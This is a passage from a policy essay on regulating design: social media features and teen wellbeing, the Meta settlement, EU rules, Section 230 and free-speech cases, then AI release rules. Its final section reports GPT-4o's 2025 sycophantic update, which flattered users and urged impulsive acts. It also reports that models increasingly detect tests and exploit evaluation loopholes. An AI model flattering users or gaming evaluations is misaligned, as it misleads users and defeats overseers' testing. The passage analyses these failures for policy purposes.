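Critics say that these features keep young people on an app longer than they want to stay, and that the extra time makes them unhappier, partly because it replaces sleep. A regulator needs evidence for both claims to justify a rule against infinite scroll on these grounds. A recommender system might also do harm through what it shows. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, describes Amnesty International research in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive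 ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. That is good evidence of what the feed can show, though it doesn't measure how children respond.

### What two juries and a judge decided

American plaintiffs have focused on design because federal law protects platforms from most claims about what their users post. Two cases reached verdicts in March 2026.

In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a 20-year-old woman who had used their apps since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, and put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube. Under California law, the companies' negligence had to be a "substantial factor" in her harm, meaning more than a trivial one, but it didn't have to be the only or main cause. The verdict therefore supports a claim about one person and the apps as a whole, and doesn't show whether she would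 have been well if the apps had been the same but without autoplay.

In the first stage of New Mexico's case against Meta, a Santa Fe jury imposed $375 million in penalties under the state's consumer protection law for misleading people about safety and taking unfair advantage of children. Because this stage concerned Meta's conduct, the state did not have to show which feature caused harm. A judge then considered whether the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the whole public shares, such as health. In August the judge found that Meta's design was a cause of harm to young people and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund to repair that harm.

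The judge also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram but declined to order changes to their algorithms. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*, the remedy focuses on child sexual exploitation and abuse and also covers AI chatbots. An order about algorithms would have been much harder to write, because evidence that a design contributes to harm doesn't show which design would be safer. A court that told Meta to stop ranking posts by expected viewing time would have to decide how Meta should rank them instead.

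### Experiments that took people off the apps

A randomised experiment can show cause, which a court has to infer at trial. Researchers pay some volunteers to stop using an app, let others keep using it, and compare how the two groups feel. Because the volunteers are assigned at random, the groups should otherwise be alike.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid American Facebook users about $100 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day. People watched more television alone and saw more of their friends and family. Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people ranked by well-being up three or four places. After the payments ended, Facebook use was still about a fifth lower.

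Much larger experiments before the 2020 election, with nearly 20,000 Facebook users and over 15,000 Instagram users, found smaller gains. People who stayed off the platform for six weeks did better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who stayed off for only one, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Instagram gain came mainly from women under 25.

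Even these small numbers may be too high, because people know whether they have quit, and someone who expects to feel better without Facebook may report feeling better. Meta raised this objection to its own research. According to court filings, the company found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, but it did not publish the result.

Christopher Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments and found an average effect he could not distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who think social media has greatly harmed teenagers, reply that he mixed experiments lasting several weeks with very short ones, in which people may have been in withdrawal.

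The experiments may also be measuring the wrong thing, because removing one user at a time doesn't show what would happen if everyone left. Someone who quits alone still has friends who make plans on Instagram. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students what they would accept to leave an app for four weeks. On average they wanted $59 to leave TikTok while other students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college to leave, themselves included. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. This resembles Braess's paradox, where each driver gains by taking a new road but all of them would be better off without it.

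Facebook opened at one American college after another between 2004 and 2006, which provides evidence about its effects on whole groups. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared students' answers to health surveys at colleges that already had Facebook and colleges that didn't. Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. But Facebook had no infinite scroll then, and no "like" button until 2009. The harm seems to have come from students comparing themselves with one another. If so, removing the newer features would leave part of the harm in place.

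### Experiments on single features

Researchers have tested the recommender system more than any other feature. In the largest test, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give more than 40,000 consenting adults either their normal feed or one that showed the newest posts first, for three months around the 2020 election. Time on Facebook fell by about a fifth with the chronological feed, and time on Instagram fell by less. Some of the Instagram users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. The experiment was designed to study political attitudes, which did not change measurably, so it supports the critics' claim that the recommender system increases use but leaves open whether the added use causes harm.

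Researchers can also change a feed without the company's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) had about 1,200 volunteers install a browser extension that reordered the posts in their X feeds. Seeing fewer hostile political posts for ten days improved volunteers' feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. So what a recommender system promotes can affect how people feel, at least about politics.

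Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues (2025) asked 76 Netflix users to turn off autoplay, and the users then watched less each day and in shorter sessions. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) divided 237 people into groups that received notifications on different schedules for two weeks. People who received them in three batches a day were in a better mood and felt more in control of their phones. People who received none benefited little and became more anxious about missing out, so muting all notifications may be worse than batching them.

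Instagram hid "like" counts for some of its users as a test and saw no change in overall measures of well-being, according to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021. No comparable experiment has isolated the effect on young people's mental health of infinite scroll, the feature critics mention most often.

There is an arithmetical reason why evidence on single features is thin. To detect an effect reliably, an experiment needs roughly this many people in each group:

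people per group = 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, the gain from leaving Facebook, takes about 4,400 people in each group. If a chronological feed cut time on the platform by a fifth and so delivered a fifth of the gain, or 0.012, an experiment would need about 111,000 people in each group. Measuring how people felt beforehand would reduce that number, but the experiment would still be too large for most universities. Instagram has enough users to run such a test at any time.

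An average loss of 0.012 standard deviations could mean that every user loses a trivial amount, or that one in fifty loses 0.6 standard deviations, which is serious, while the rest lose nothing. A regulator would probably ignore the first case and act on the second. Most of the experiments studied adults, though the proposed rules are for children.

The evidence supports some design rules better than others. There is fairly good evidence that feeds and autoplay increase use, and reasonable evidence that using social media less helps some people a little. The evidence is too weak to show that any one feature damages teenagers' mental health. A legislature could still restrict a feature because it is manipulative, or because users would lose little, but it should give that as its reason.

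Evidence for limits on total time is more direct. Thai, Davis and colleagues (2023) studied 220 students aged 17 to 25 who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and used social media heavily. Half had to limit their use to an hour a day for three weeks. They averaged 78 minutes a day, compared with 188 in the other group, and felt better about their appearance and weight. The benefit is probably smaller for an ordinary teenager, who is less distressed and uses social media less.

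### The settlement between Meta and the states

Four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. They sued over the company's product design, business practices and alleged misrepresentations, not its users' posts (Fortune, 2026). *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Meta settled with most of the country eight days after the trial began, and that the judge approved the deal the same day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement contains no finding about the effects of its features.

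Reports differ on how many attorneys general signed. The California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives 51 and lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) gives 52. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also gives 52 and includes Guam, which is missing from California's list (EFF (2026)). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* refers to 29 states, the ones in the federal case. The three states outside the deal are Texas, which settled separately for $1 billion, New Mexico, and Florida, which is still suing.

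Meta will pay about $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if its rivals accept similar terms. Most of the product changes cover users under 18.

| Feature | What the settlement does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Total time on Facebook and Instagram | Two hours a day | A parent |
| Use at night | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. | A parent |
| Notifications | Muted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and in school hours | A parent |
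| "Like" counts | Hidden by default | A parent |
| Recommender system | On, with a chronological feed as an option | The teenager, or a parent who supervises the account |
| Autoplay | On, with an option to turn it off | The teenager, or a parent who supervises the account |
| Infinite scroll | No restriction | Nobody |

The terms fit the experiments badly. Meta will hide "like" counts, although its own test found no benefit, and will leave the recommender system and autoplay on, although changing them does reduce use. Teenagers will receive four reminders a year that they can choose a chronological feed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that under 2% of young users adopted some of Meta's optional safety tools, and that less than 1% in the United States were enrolled in parental supervision. It adds that Europeans have had the option of a chronological feed for years without measurable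 gains in young people's well-being. Christian Sandvig, who studies the ethics of information technology, doubts that anyone would use it, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?*

Sandvig does think research supports the night block, because these apps disrupt sleep. A block also works regardless of which feature keeps a teenager awake. But it doesn't apply to direct messages, which Sandvig points out are a source of bullying and unwanted sexual images. Videos at least 22 minutes long also don't count towards the daily limit.

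Each limit depends on Meta knowing who is under 18. Within a year, the company must check the age of every user in the participating states. Under the settlement, commercial age checks can mistake for adults no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and no more than 3% of those aged 13 to 15. Of 1,000 users aged 16 or 17, up to 100 could therefore pass as adults and escape every restriction. The cap on errors is a design rule because an auditor can test the age check directly, whatever Meta intended. The settlement does not cap the share of adults mistaken for children, but those adults can appeal.

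The EFF objects to making everyone prove their age to restrict some users. New users who refuse the check will get a teenager's account after two weeks. The EFF also objects that teenagers can escape the restrictions only by linking their account to a parent's, which lets the parent see the names of their contacts. Limits that teenagers set for themselves would avoid this problem, and there is some evidence that such limits work. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, gave adults a tool to limit their future screen time, and it cut their use by about 16%. They estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

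### Paying the states to bring in the rivals

Meta's promise about time limits lasts five years, or up to ten if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat accept equivalent limits. If they do, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block expands to cover 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) lists three ways the rivals can join: settling, coming under a law with the same effect, or complying voluntarily and verifiably. The condition can lapse if a new app attracts at least 5 million American teenagers for half an hour a day over four months.

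There is a good argument for covering every app. Meta says that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. This has some support, because Instagram users who lost their usual feed spent some of their time on TikTok instead. *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) reports that some researchers think the limits will work only if those companies join in. That may be too strong, because the people who left Facebook in 2018 spent less time online overall, though they were adults and TikTok was much smaller then.

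Meta is paying state officials to impose its own terms on its competitors, and Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, knows of no precedent. The states would lose about $5 billion if the competitors refused, so they have a financial reason to press for these particular limits, whether or not better ones exist. TikTok copied the idea a month later. It is paying Alabama $116.2 million now and will pay another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller finds TikTok's promises about its product weaker than Meta's.

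Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology raises a similar worry in *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (Bond, 2026). He notes that rules for an industry usually come from a legislature or an agency, with safeguards for people's rights. The states' defenders can answer that Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a law on children's online safety.

An independent auditor will check whether Meta keeps its promises. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general will choose the auditor. The auditor can see Meta's raw data and internal documents and can report concerns to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The public will see only summaries.

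The auditor's choice of measurements will matter a good deal. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified that the company surveyed users about how often they encountered bullying, self-harm and violence, but published its own estimate of how much content broke its rules. That estimate leaves out posts that upset people without breaking any rule. Béjar wants an outsider to measure what young people experience.

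### Europe's duty to assess the risk

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, doesn't have to prove that a feature harmed anyone. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to users' physical and mental well-being, and Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. The Act's binding articles do not mention addictive design. But its introductory text says that an interface may "stimulate behavioural addictions", according to the DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026).

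On 6 February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken these rules by not properly assessing or reducing the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its recommender system (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The Commission said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time children spent on the app at night. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender system.

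This case is much easier to prove than the one in Los Angeles, because a company that never examined its own records of use after midnight has failed to assess the risk, even if late scrolling later turns out to be harmless. The company should have to do the assessment it skipped, but the remedy goes further, and it isn't obvious that the company should also have to remove infinite scroll, whose effect nobody has isolated.

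In November the Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok had not dealt with the danger of users falling into "rabbit holes" of harmful videos. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". The Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta in 2026. The companies can reply or offer changes before any final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

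The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024, two years before the finding on addictive design. Dittmer blames the slow pace on a law that relies on the platforms' own reports and leaves regulators to prove a breach without clear standards. She wants binding design standards, including an end to infinite scroll and autoplay, and wants companies to prove with specific evidence that they comply.

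In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Much will depend on how the final laws test for it. If they list features, an inspector can check for them by opening an app, but the list will catch harmless uses, such as a museum's endless page of paintings, and miss features invented later. If the test is whether a design encourages compulsive use, the laws will cover new features, but every case will need the kind of evidence that is now missing.

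### How regulators could find out

Platforms routinely test new features on random groups of users, so they could also measure the effect of removing a feature. A law could require a company to switch off infinite scroll for a random sample of teenagers and give independent researchers the results for sleep and mood as well as minutes of use. This process duty would specify a precise test, and the sample could be large enough to detect small effects. The company would have to ask the teenagers and their parents for consent, and some would refuse.

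Such an experiment would still treat each user separately and ignore the influence of their friends. A trial in Bradford, England, which the psychologist Amy Orben helps to lead, is designed to avoid this by assigning whole year groups of pupils aged 12 to 15 to a one-hour daily limit and a night curfew, so that classmates face the same rules. But it will test the daily limit and curfew together and will not isolate the effect of any one feature.

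The American settlement allows another comparison, because teenagers in Georgia will have the new limits, while those in Florida, which refused the deal, will not unless Meta extends them. Researchers could track teenagers' sleep and mental health in both states from before the change, as Indriawan and colleagues did with share trading in Taiwan and South Korea. But if Georgia's teenagers improved, researchers could not tell whether the night block, the daily limit or the hidden "like" counts had helped them.

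## Free speech and democratic limits on design rules

An American legislature may be unable to restrict a feature even with good evidence that it harms teenagers, because choosing and arranging posts may count as speech. A law that made newspapers print stories in the order they arrived would stop editors from deciding which stories matter most, and the First Amendment protects that decision. Platforms argue that a rule against ranking posts does the same to them. A legislature could also use such a rule to censor a platform that promoted posts it disliked.

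### Section 230 and a platform's own design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not the site. Congress wanted sites to be able to remove some offensive posts without becoming liable for the ones they missed.

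Lawyers who sue over design rely heavily on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that showed a user's speed on a photo or video, and many users believed that the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. Three young men died when their car ran off the road at over 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened the app to record their speed. The Ninth Circuit let two of the families sue because they claimed that Snap had made a dangerous product, and Snap could have removed the filter without changing anything its users posted.

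Other features are harder to separate from users' posts. In *Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), a case about an anonymous messaging app, the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim that anonymity was a design defect, because the harm came from what other users wrote. But it allowed a claim about the company's own conduct, that it had broken its promise to unmask bullies.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits against social media companies, ruled on the features one by one in 2023. She allowed claims over weak parental controls, poor age checks and accounts that are hard to delete, but held that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive use. The state judge in the Los Angeles trial, however, let the jury consider such features.

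Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) that a platform's design cannot be separated from its content. He imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but where every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, so the harm comes from the posts. He also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design and content "illusory" because a platform's settings are editorial decisions about how to present other people's posts.

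The paint example shows that the posts are necessary for the harm, but the feature may still add to it. When Netflix users turned off autoplay, they watched less, although the shows were the same. The objection is stronger against rules on recommender systems, which only choose and order posts.

Meta and TikTok asked the Ninth Circuit to rule on Section 230 before the trials, but it dismissed their appeals on 10 August 2026. The decision, *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), explains that Section 230 gives a company a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued. Only immunity from suit justifies an early appeal, because it would be worthless after a trial, while a company can still raise a defence on appeal then.

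The court therefore left open whether Section 230 covers features such as infinite scroll and recommender systems. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that it also did not decide whether the statute protects a company that fails to warn users about addictive design. About 2,400 federal lawsuits could depend on the answers. Meta's settlement with the states ended one case that might have settled these questions, and the first trials brought by school districts don't start until February 2027. The judges may want to narrow the statute. Goldman (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* that a panel of the same court criticised it this spring in a case about Facebook's role in violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar.

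### What *Moody v. NetChoice* left open

If a platform loses Section 230 protection because a feature is its own design, it can argue that the feature must then be its own speech. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from the law firm Crowell, describes this trade-off, which depends on how courts read *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

Moody v. NetChoice concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both laws back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Facebook and YouTube make protected editorial choices when they apply their content standards to their main feeds. She relied on older cases about compilations of other people's speech. In 1974 the court had struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised.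 In 1995 it had let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a group whose message they didn't want to convey.

Kagan wrote in a footnote that her opinion does not address feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also asked about an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts they will like.

### California's law on personalised feeds

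California's SB 976, also passed in 2024, tests that open question. Platforms need a parent's consent to show a minor a feed chosen using information about the minor or the minor's device. Without consent, they may still show posts that the minor searches for or expressly asks to see. Like the limits on rent software, this design rule restricts the data a system may use.

The industry group NetChoice first challenged the whole law. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit described a spectrum on which an algorithm that carries out human editorial directions is likely to be speech, while one that only gives users what they appear to want probably isn't. A court has to examine each platform's algorithm to place it on the spectrum, so Google, Meta and TikTok then sued separately.

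American courts apply their hardest test, strict scrutiny, to rules that depend on the content of speech, and an easier test to content-neutral rules. Small differences in design therefore led to different results.

| Provision of SB 976 | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bans personalised feeds for minors without a parent's consent | In force | The companies did not show that their feeds express a message |
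| Hides "like" counts from minors by default | Blocked | It restricts a particular message, and the state could promote voluntary filters instead |
| Makes minors' accounts private by default | In force | It applies whatever the posts are about, and could plausibly reduce use |
| Requires age checks from 2027 | Not yet decided | The state had not written the detailed rules when the court considered them |

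The provision on "like" counts forbids a platform from telling a teenager one particular fact, although it resembles a pure design rule. Less than a year after that ruling, California signed the settlement in which Meta agreed to hide "like" counts from teenagers by default. A state can thus obtain through negotiation a feature that it could not require by law. Meta can waive its own right to object, but its users were not parties to the settlement.

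On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the ban on personalised feeds in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The companies argued that they were telling users they would find these posts interesting. Davila replied that the companies never decide which posts are interesting. Their software works this out from the user's own history, so the feed is "merely a mirror" and doesn't express the managers' own opinions of the posts.

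He also separated the process into two stages. Companies first remove or demote posts that break their standards, such as hate speech. This step expresses a moral judgment, and SB 976 does not regulate it. Software then ranks the remaining posts. Meta's system, for example, predicts how likely a user is to like each post, comment on it or finish the video, and combines the predictions into one score. In Davila's view, choosing engagement as the goal does not express anything either. He added that minors do not lose access to any post, because they can still search for it.

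Suppose a platform scores each post by adding the chance of a like to five times the chance of a comment. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 15. A post with a 4% chance of each scores 24, so it appears first. If likes and comments counted equally, the first post would rank higher, by 11 to 8. Someone at the platform chose to count a comment as five likes, and that choice changes what millions of people see. On Davila's reasoning, the choice is still not speech, because the formula ignores what the posts say.

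Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, disagrees. He argues in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026) that programmers make an editorial choice when they decide to show people what will interest them. He asks why the Constitution should protect a judgment that a post is bad but not a judgment that it is interesting. The newspaper comparison supports him because an editor who prints whatever sells has the same rights as one who prints what she thinks is important. But editors have usually read the stories they print, while the people who design ranking software never see most of the posts it ranks.

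Calvert's stronger argument is that Kagan's footnote covers only feeds that respond *solely* to users' behaviour, and she had found that Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds also reflect the companies' content standards. Davila answered that including some moderation in a feed does not make the whole feed speech, and that the law restricts only the personalisation. Whether engineers can cleanly separate personalisation from moderation is partly a question of fact. Davila's ruling is preliminary, and he noted that further evidence could show that the provisions are unconstitutional.

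The companies appealed, and on 21 August Davila refused to suspend the law during the appeal because they had not shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In September the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block the law, and the state filed its arguments on 6 October, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). If the appeal judges agree with Davila and later hold that Section 230 does not cover recommender systems, platforms could lose both free speech and Section 230 protection for the same feature.

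### Free speech and other software

The First Amendment also affects rules on pricing software. New York makes many retailers display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" beside any price set that way. Retailers sued, arguing that the state was forcing them to speak. The law firm Benesch's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Survives First Amendment Challenge* (2025) explains that a federal judge, Jed Rakoff, dismissed the case in October 2025. He applied a lenient test that lets the state require commercial disclosures businesses would rather not make, as long as they are factual and uncontroversial, are not unduly burdensome, and reasonably serve the state's interest in preventing deception.

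A rule that limits which data software may use can face a stricter First Amendment test. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred drug companies from using a doctor's prescribing records to market drugs to that doctor. The platforms cited this case against SB 976, but Davila found it different because the drug companies already had a message and used the data to make it more persuasive. A vendor of rent software could also cite *Sorrell* against a ban on using competitors' data, since the vendor does send landlords a message, the recommended rent. It would still have to overcome the state's interest in preventing price fixing, which Vermont's law did not involve.

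### Rules that nobody can see or argue with

A design rule can survive every free speech challenge and still lack democratic support. A driver who breaks a speed limit on the way to a hospital can explain why to a police officer or a judge, but a speed hump slows him regardless. Software can also hide its rules, as Grimmelmann warned, so the people it restricts may not know what to object to.

Almada (2023), in *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures*, argues that engineers end up writing much of the rule. The law binds the designer, whose system then binds everyone who uses it, and engineers have to turn the law's general words into code. SB 976, for example, lets a platform rank posts by a creator whom the user "expressly and unambiguously" requested. An engineer has to decide whether tapping a heart on one video counts as a request. Voters didn't choose that engineer,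 and the public isn't consulted before the decision.

This problem gets worse over time, because judges can reinterpret an old statute, but code keeps applying its designer's interpretation until someone rewrites it. Almada points out that some systems run for decades and that their replacements often copy their behaviour. A filter built to remove hate speech may keep deleting jokes after people's views of them have changed. Old code also survives easily. Knight Capital's faulty feature was still on the firm's servers nine years after anyone had used it.

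Almada doesn't measure how often rules persist in this way. The danger is probably greatest in banks and government offices, where replacing a system is expensive and risky. Social media companies change their apps constantly, and if California repealed SB 976, they would have a financial reason to restore personalised feeds quickly.

A law can reduce these problems by setting a date for a design rule to be reviewed or to expire. The RealPage decree ends after seven years at most, and officials can seek changes before then. But a review achieves little if nobody can alter the code. Almada therefore suggests that regulators require modular software, in which engineers can change one part without rebuilding the rest, and logs that help trace a bad result to its cause. If a daily time limit is a number stored in one place, a legislature can change it from one hour to two with little difficulty.

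Publishing specifications would let people see the rule. Anyone can look up how far a share price may move before trading stops, so investors and academics can argue that the band is too narrow. A regulator could likewise require platforms to publish how they interpret a term such as "expressly requested". But publishing the details of an age check or a spam filter also helps people evade it.

Users also need a way to challenge individual mistakes. Under the Meta settlement, adults can appeal if the age check misclassifies them as children. Challenging the rule itself is harder. In the 2025 case, the Ninth Circuit held that the industry group could not rely on the interests of internet users at large when it challenged the age checks on its members' behalf. Users who think the checks burden their speech have to bring their own case, and few people would sue over an app. Almada also suggests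 involving the people a system will affect in its design. This costs less than a lawsuit, but he doubts that it can represent people who will live with the system decades later.

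## Rules on how AI models are built and released

A programmer can look up an app's daily time limit in its code, but not how a chatbot will answer a worried teenager. The chatbot's answer depends on billions of numerical settings, called weights, which training adjusts automatically. Developers find out what a model does largely by trying it, so a rule that applies before release depends on whatever tests people have thought of by then. OpenAI's tests missed a serious problem in spring 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

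### How an update made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI finished releasing its GPT‑4o update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

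In the last stage of training, the model writes replies, several signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

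Suppose a user plans to spend his life savings on a café and asks what ChatGPT thinks. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a gushing reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. The main signal starts with all the weight, and two engineers each move 20% of the total to user approval. With either change alone, the frank reply still scores higher, 0.70 to 0.58. With both, the gushing reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.60. This is emergent harm within a single product, and an engineer who tested the changes one at a time would not find it.

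OpenAI's automated tests of the finished update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users. It had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had no test for it in its release process. Two days after the full release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

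### What each kind of rule would have caught

A conduct rule that required bad intent would not have covered OpenAI's release of the sycophantic model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Spec had a section on avoiding sycophancy, so OpenAI had released a model that behaved in a way the company did not want. A conduct rule would work better against a company that discovered the flattery and kept the update because people used the chatbot more. Under a negligence rule, OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers would be useful evidence, but someone would first have to prove an injury.

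A design rule could have banned training on users' ratings. That would have removed one likely cause, but also a useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Regulators also had little reason to write such a rule before April 2025. A limit on the model's behaviour would be better. An inspector could ask the model to mark 1,000 essays twice, saying once that the user wrote the essay and once that a stranger did, and fail the model if the average marks differed too much. This test might well have caught the update if someone had thought of flattery in advance. But a developer could train a model to mark essays fairly without stopping it from praising bad business plans.

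An outcome rule would have been hard to apply. The harm was a few days of bad advice spread over hundreds of millions of people, and almost none of them could have proved how much it hurt them.

A general process duty would probably have failed too, because OpenAI already had an elaborate process and followed it. A more specific duty might have worked. If the law had made developers test for every behaviour that their own published principles forbid, OpenAI would have had to test for flattery. OpenAI has since voluntarily promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when users like the model.

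The law could require developers to keep the previous version of a model ready and be able to restore it within a set time, which would help even with faults nobody predicted. OpenAI could do this because ChatGPT runs on computers it controls. A developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download can't recall the copies, so tests before release matter much more for those models.

### How well tests predict behaviour after release

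Testing AI models before release can lead developers to add safeguards without waiting for an attack. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Nobody knows how much harm those safeguards prevented.

Tests have become less reliable as proof that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

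Rare failures are difficult to find even when a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If a developer tries 10,000 conversations and sees no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. If 500 million people each had one conversation with the model in a week, up to 150,000 of them could receive dangerous advice. More test conversations would reduce this uncertainty, but they would not have helped OpenAI, because its trial measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery.

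How well an AI system performs also depends on where it is used. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI developer Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to staff who asked for them and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version, with better oversight tools and a second AI agent as its chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. But the same system then lost more than $1,000 at *The Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

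These cases show that tests can miss problems, but not how often. To find out, researchers would have to compare many models' test results with the harm each model later caused. New state laws will require reports of serious incidents, but California will publish only anonymised totals, so outsiders won't be able to match an incident to a model's test results.

### What current law requires

The EU's AI Act applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those intended for use in courts or in deciding who gets into a school. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Article 9 imposes a process duty, which requires providers to identify foreseeable risks, test the system, adopt safeguards and keep reviewing them until someone judges the remaining risk acceptable. Article 11 requires technical documentation.

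Other rules cover design. A high-risk system must be able to log events, and people must be able to oversee it and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. An inspector can press the button and see whether the system halts safely. The European Commission's *Article 15* is vaguer, because it requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider declares what that level is.

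None of these rules for high-risk systems applies yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, as the Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows. Under a smaller design rule, providers had until 2 December 2026 to build in ways of identifying AI-generated content.

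General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have separate rules. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful ones have had to evaluate them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers that sign it write a safety framework and send regulators a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. The EU's AI Office was due to gain its full enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, ComplexDiscovery reported.

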